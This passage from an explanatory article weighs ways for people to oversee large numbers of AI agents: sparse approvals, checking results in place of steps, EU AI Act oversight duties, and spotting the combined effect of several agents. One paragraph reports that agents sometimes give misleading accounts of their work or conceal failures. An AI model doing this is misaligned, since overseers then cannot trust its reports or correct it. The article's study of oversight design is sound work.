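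The two groups of researchers partly agree, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require human judgement. A harder problem is that a person who receives requests about only three of 10,000 actions won't have been following the work each request concerns. Reid and colleagues suggest setting aside a share of decisions for people, partly to keep them in practice.

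Having an engineer work through six difficult requests a day, including some that the software could have decided alone, seems better than returning to manual approval of everything. The engineer would probably learn more from it. Clicking yes hundreds of times a day exercises little skill, and the testers in Anthropic's trial caught few dangerous commands that way.

### Checking the result instead of the steps

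For some tasks, nobody needs to approve the agents' steps. Live Science (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. That many agents form almost 50 million pairs, but they produced a proof that a computer could check, and a proof that passes is correct however the agents found it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, which is a much smaller job than following the agents' work.

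Checking the result avoids the problem of counting combinations, because there is one outcome to judge however many steps led to it. This works only if the test is reliable and the steps do no harm before the test, as with a failed attempt at a proof, which uses only computing time.

Reid and colleagues explain that agents do well at software because programs can check much of the output and mistakes show up quickly. Few other tasks are this easy to check. Legal work needs review by a qualified practitioner. In long-term planning, there is no correct answer to compare a plan with, and early mistakes affect every later step.

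| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can the steps do harm first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | Yes, automatically | Hardly |
| Writing code in a separate copy | Partly, with tests and review | Little, until someone merges it |
| Drafting a contract | Yes, but it takes a lawyer | Little, until someone signs it |
| Reorganising a live database | Partly | Yes |
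| Emailing every customer | Only after it is too late | Yes |

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that checking results is enough for agents in general. AI systems make kinds of mistakes that reviewers don't detect, and agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did or conceal failures. Developers also tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These doubts hardly apply to formal proofs, because the checking program doesn't rely on the agents' account. They are serious for code, since BulkPR-Bench showed that ordinary tests can miss conflicts between changes.

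Many tasks can be split so that people check the result before anything irreversible happens. Agents could reorganise a copy of the shop's database, and the engineer could compare the numbers of orders, customers and payments in the copy with those in the original before switching over. That replaces dozens of approvals with one decision about the combined result. The engineer can't test the email to customers by sending it, but can read the final text and the list of recipients beforehand.

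### What EU law will ask of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene in, override, reverse or disregard it.

The National Law Review (July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Agents that maintain an online shop would probably not count as high-risk, but agents that screen job applicants would.

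Article 14 does not limit how many agents or requests one person may oversee. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list overseers' duties with little regard for whether people can carry them out at each decision.

An overseer who reviews each agent's output separately may miss the agents' combined effect. Suppose one recruitment agent rejects applicants with gaps in their work history, another rejects those who can't work evenings, and a third rejects those who live far away. The overseer might find each rule defensible, yet together the rules could exclude nearly every parent of young children. To notice this, the overseer would have to look at who remains after all three agents have finished.

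In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to identify what effective oversight requires. The overseer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and step in before small deviations become failures. They argue that the companies that build and deploy agents share responsibility for making this possible. When one person at a company oversees many agents, records showing that the person catches planted conflicts would be far better evidence of effective oversight than a log of approvals.
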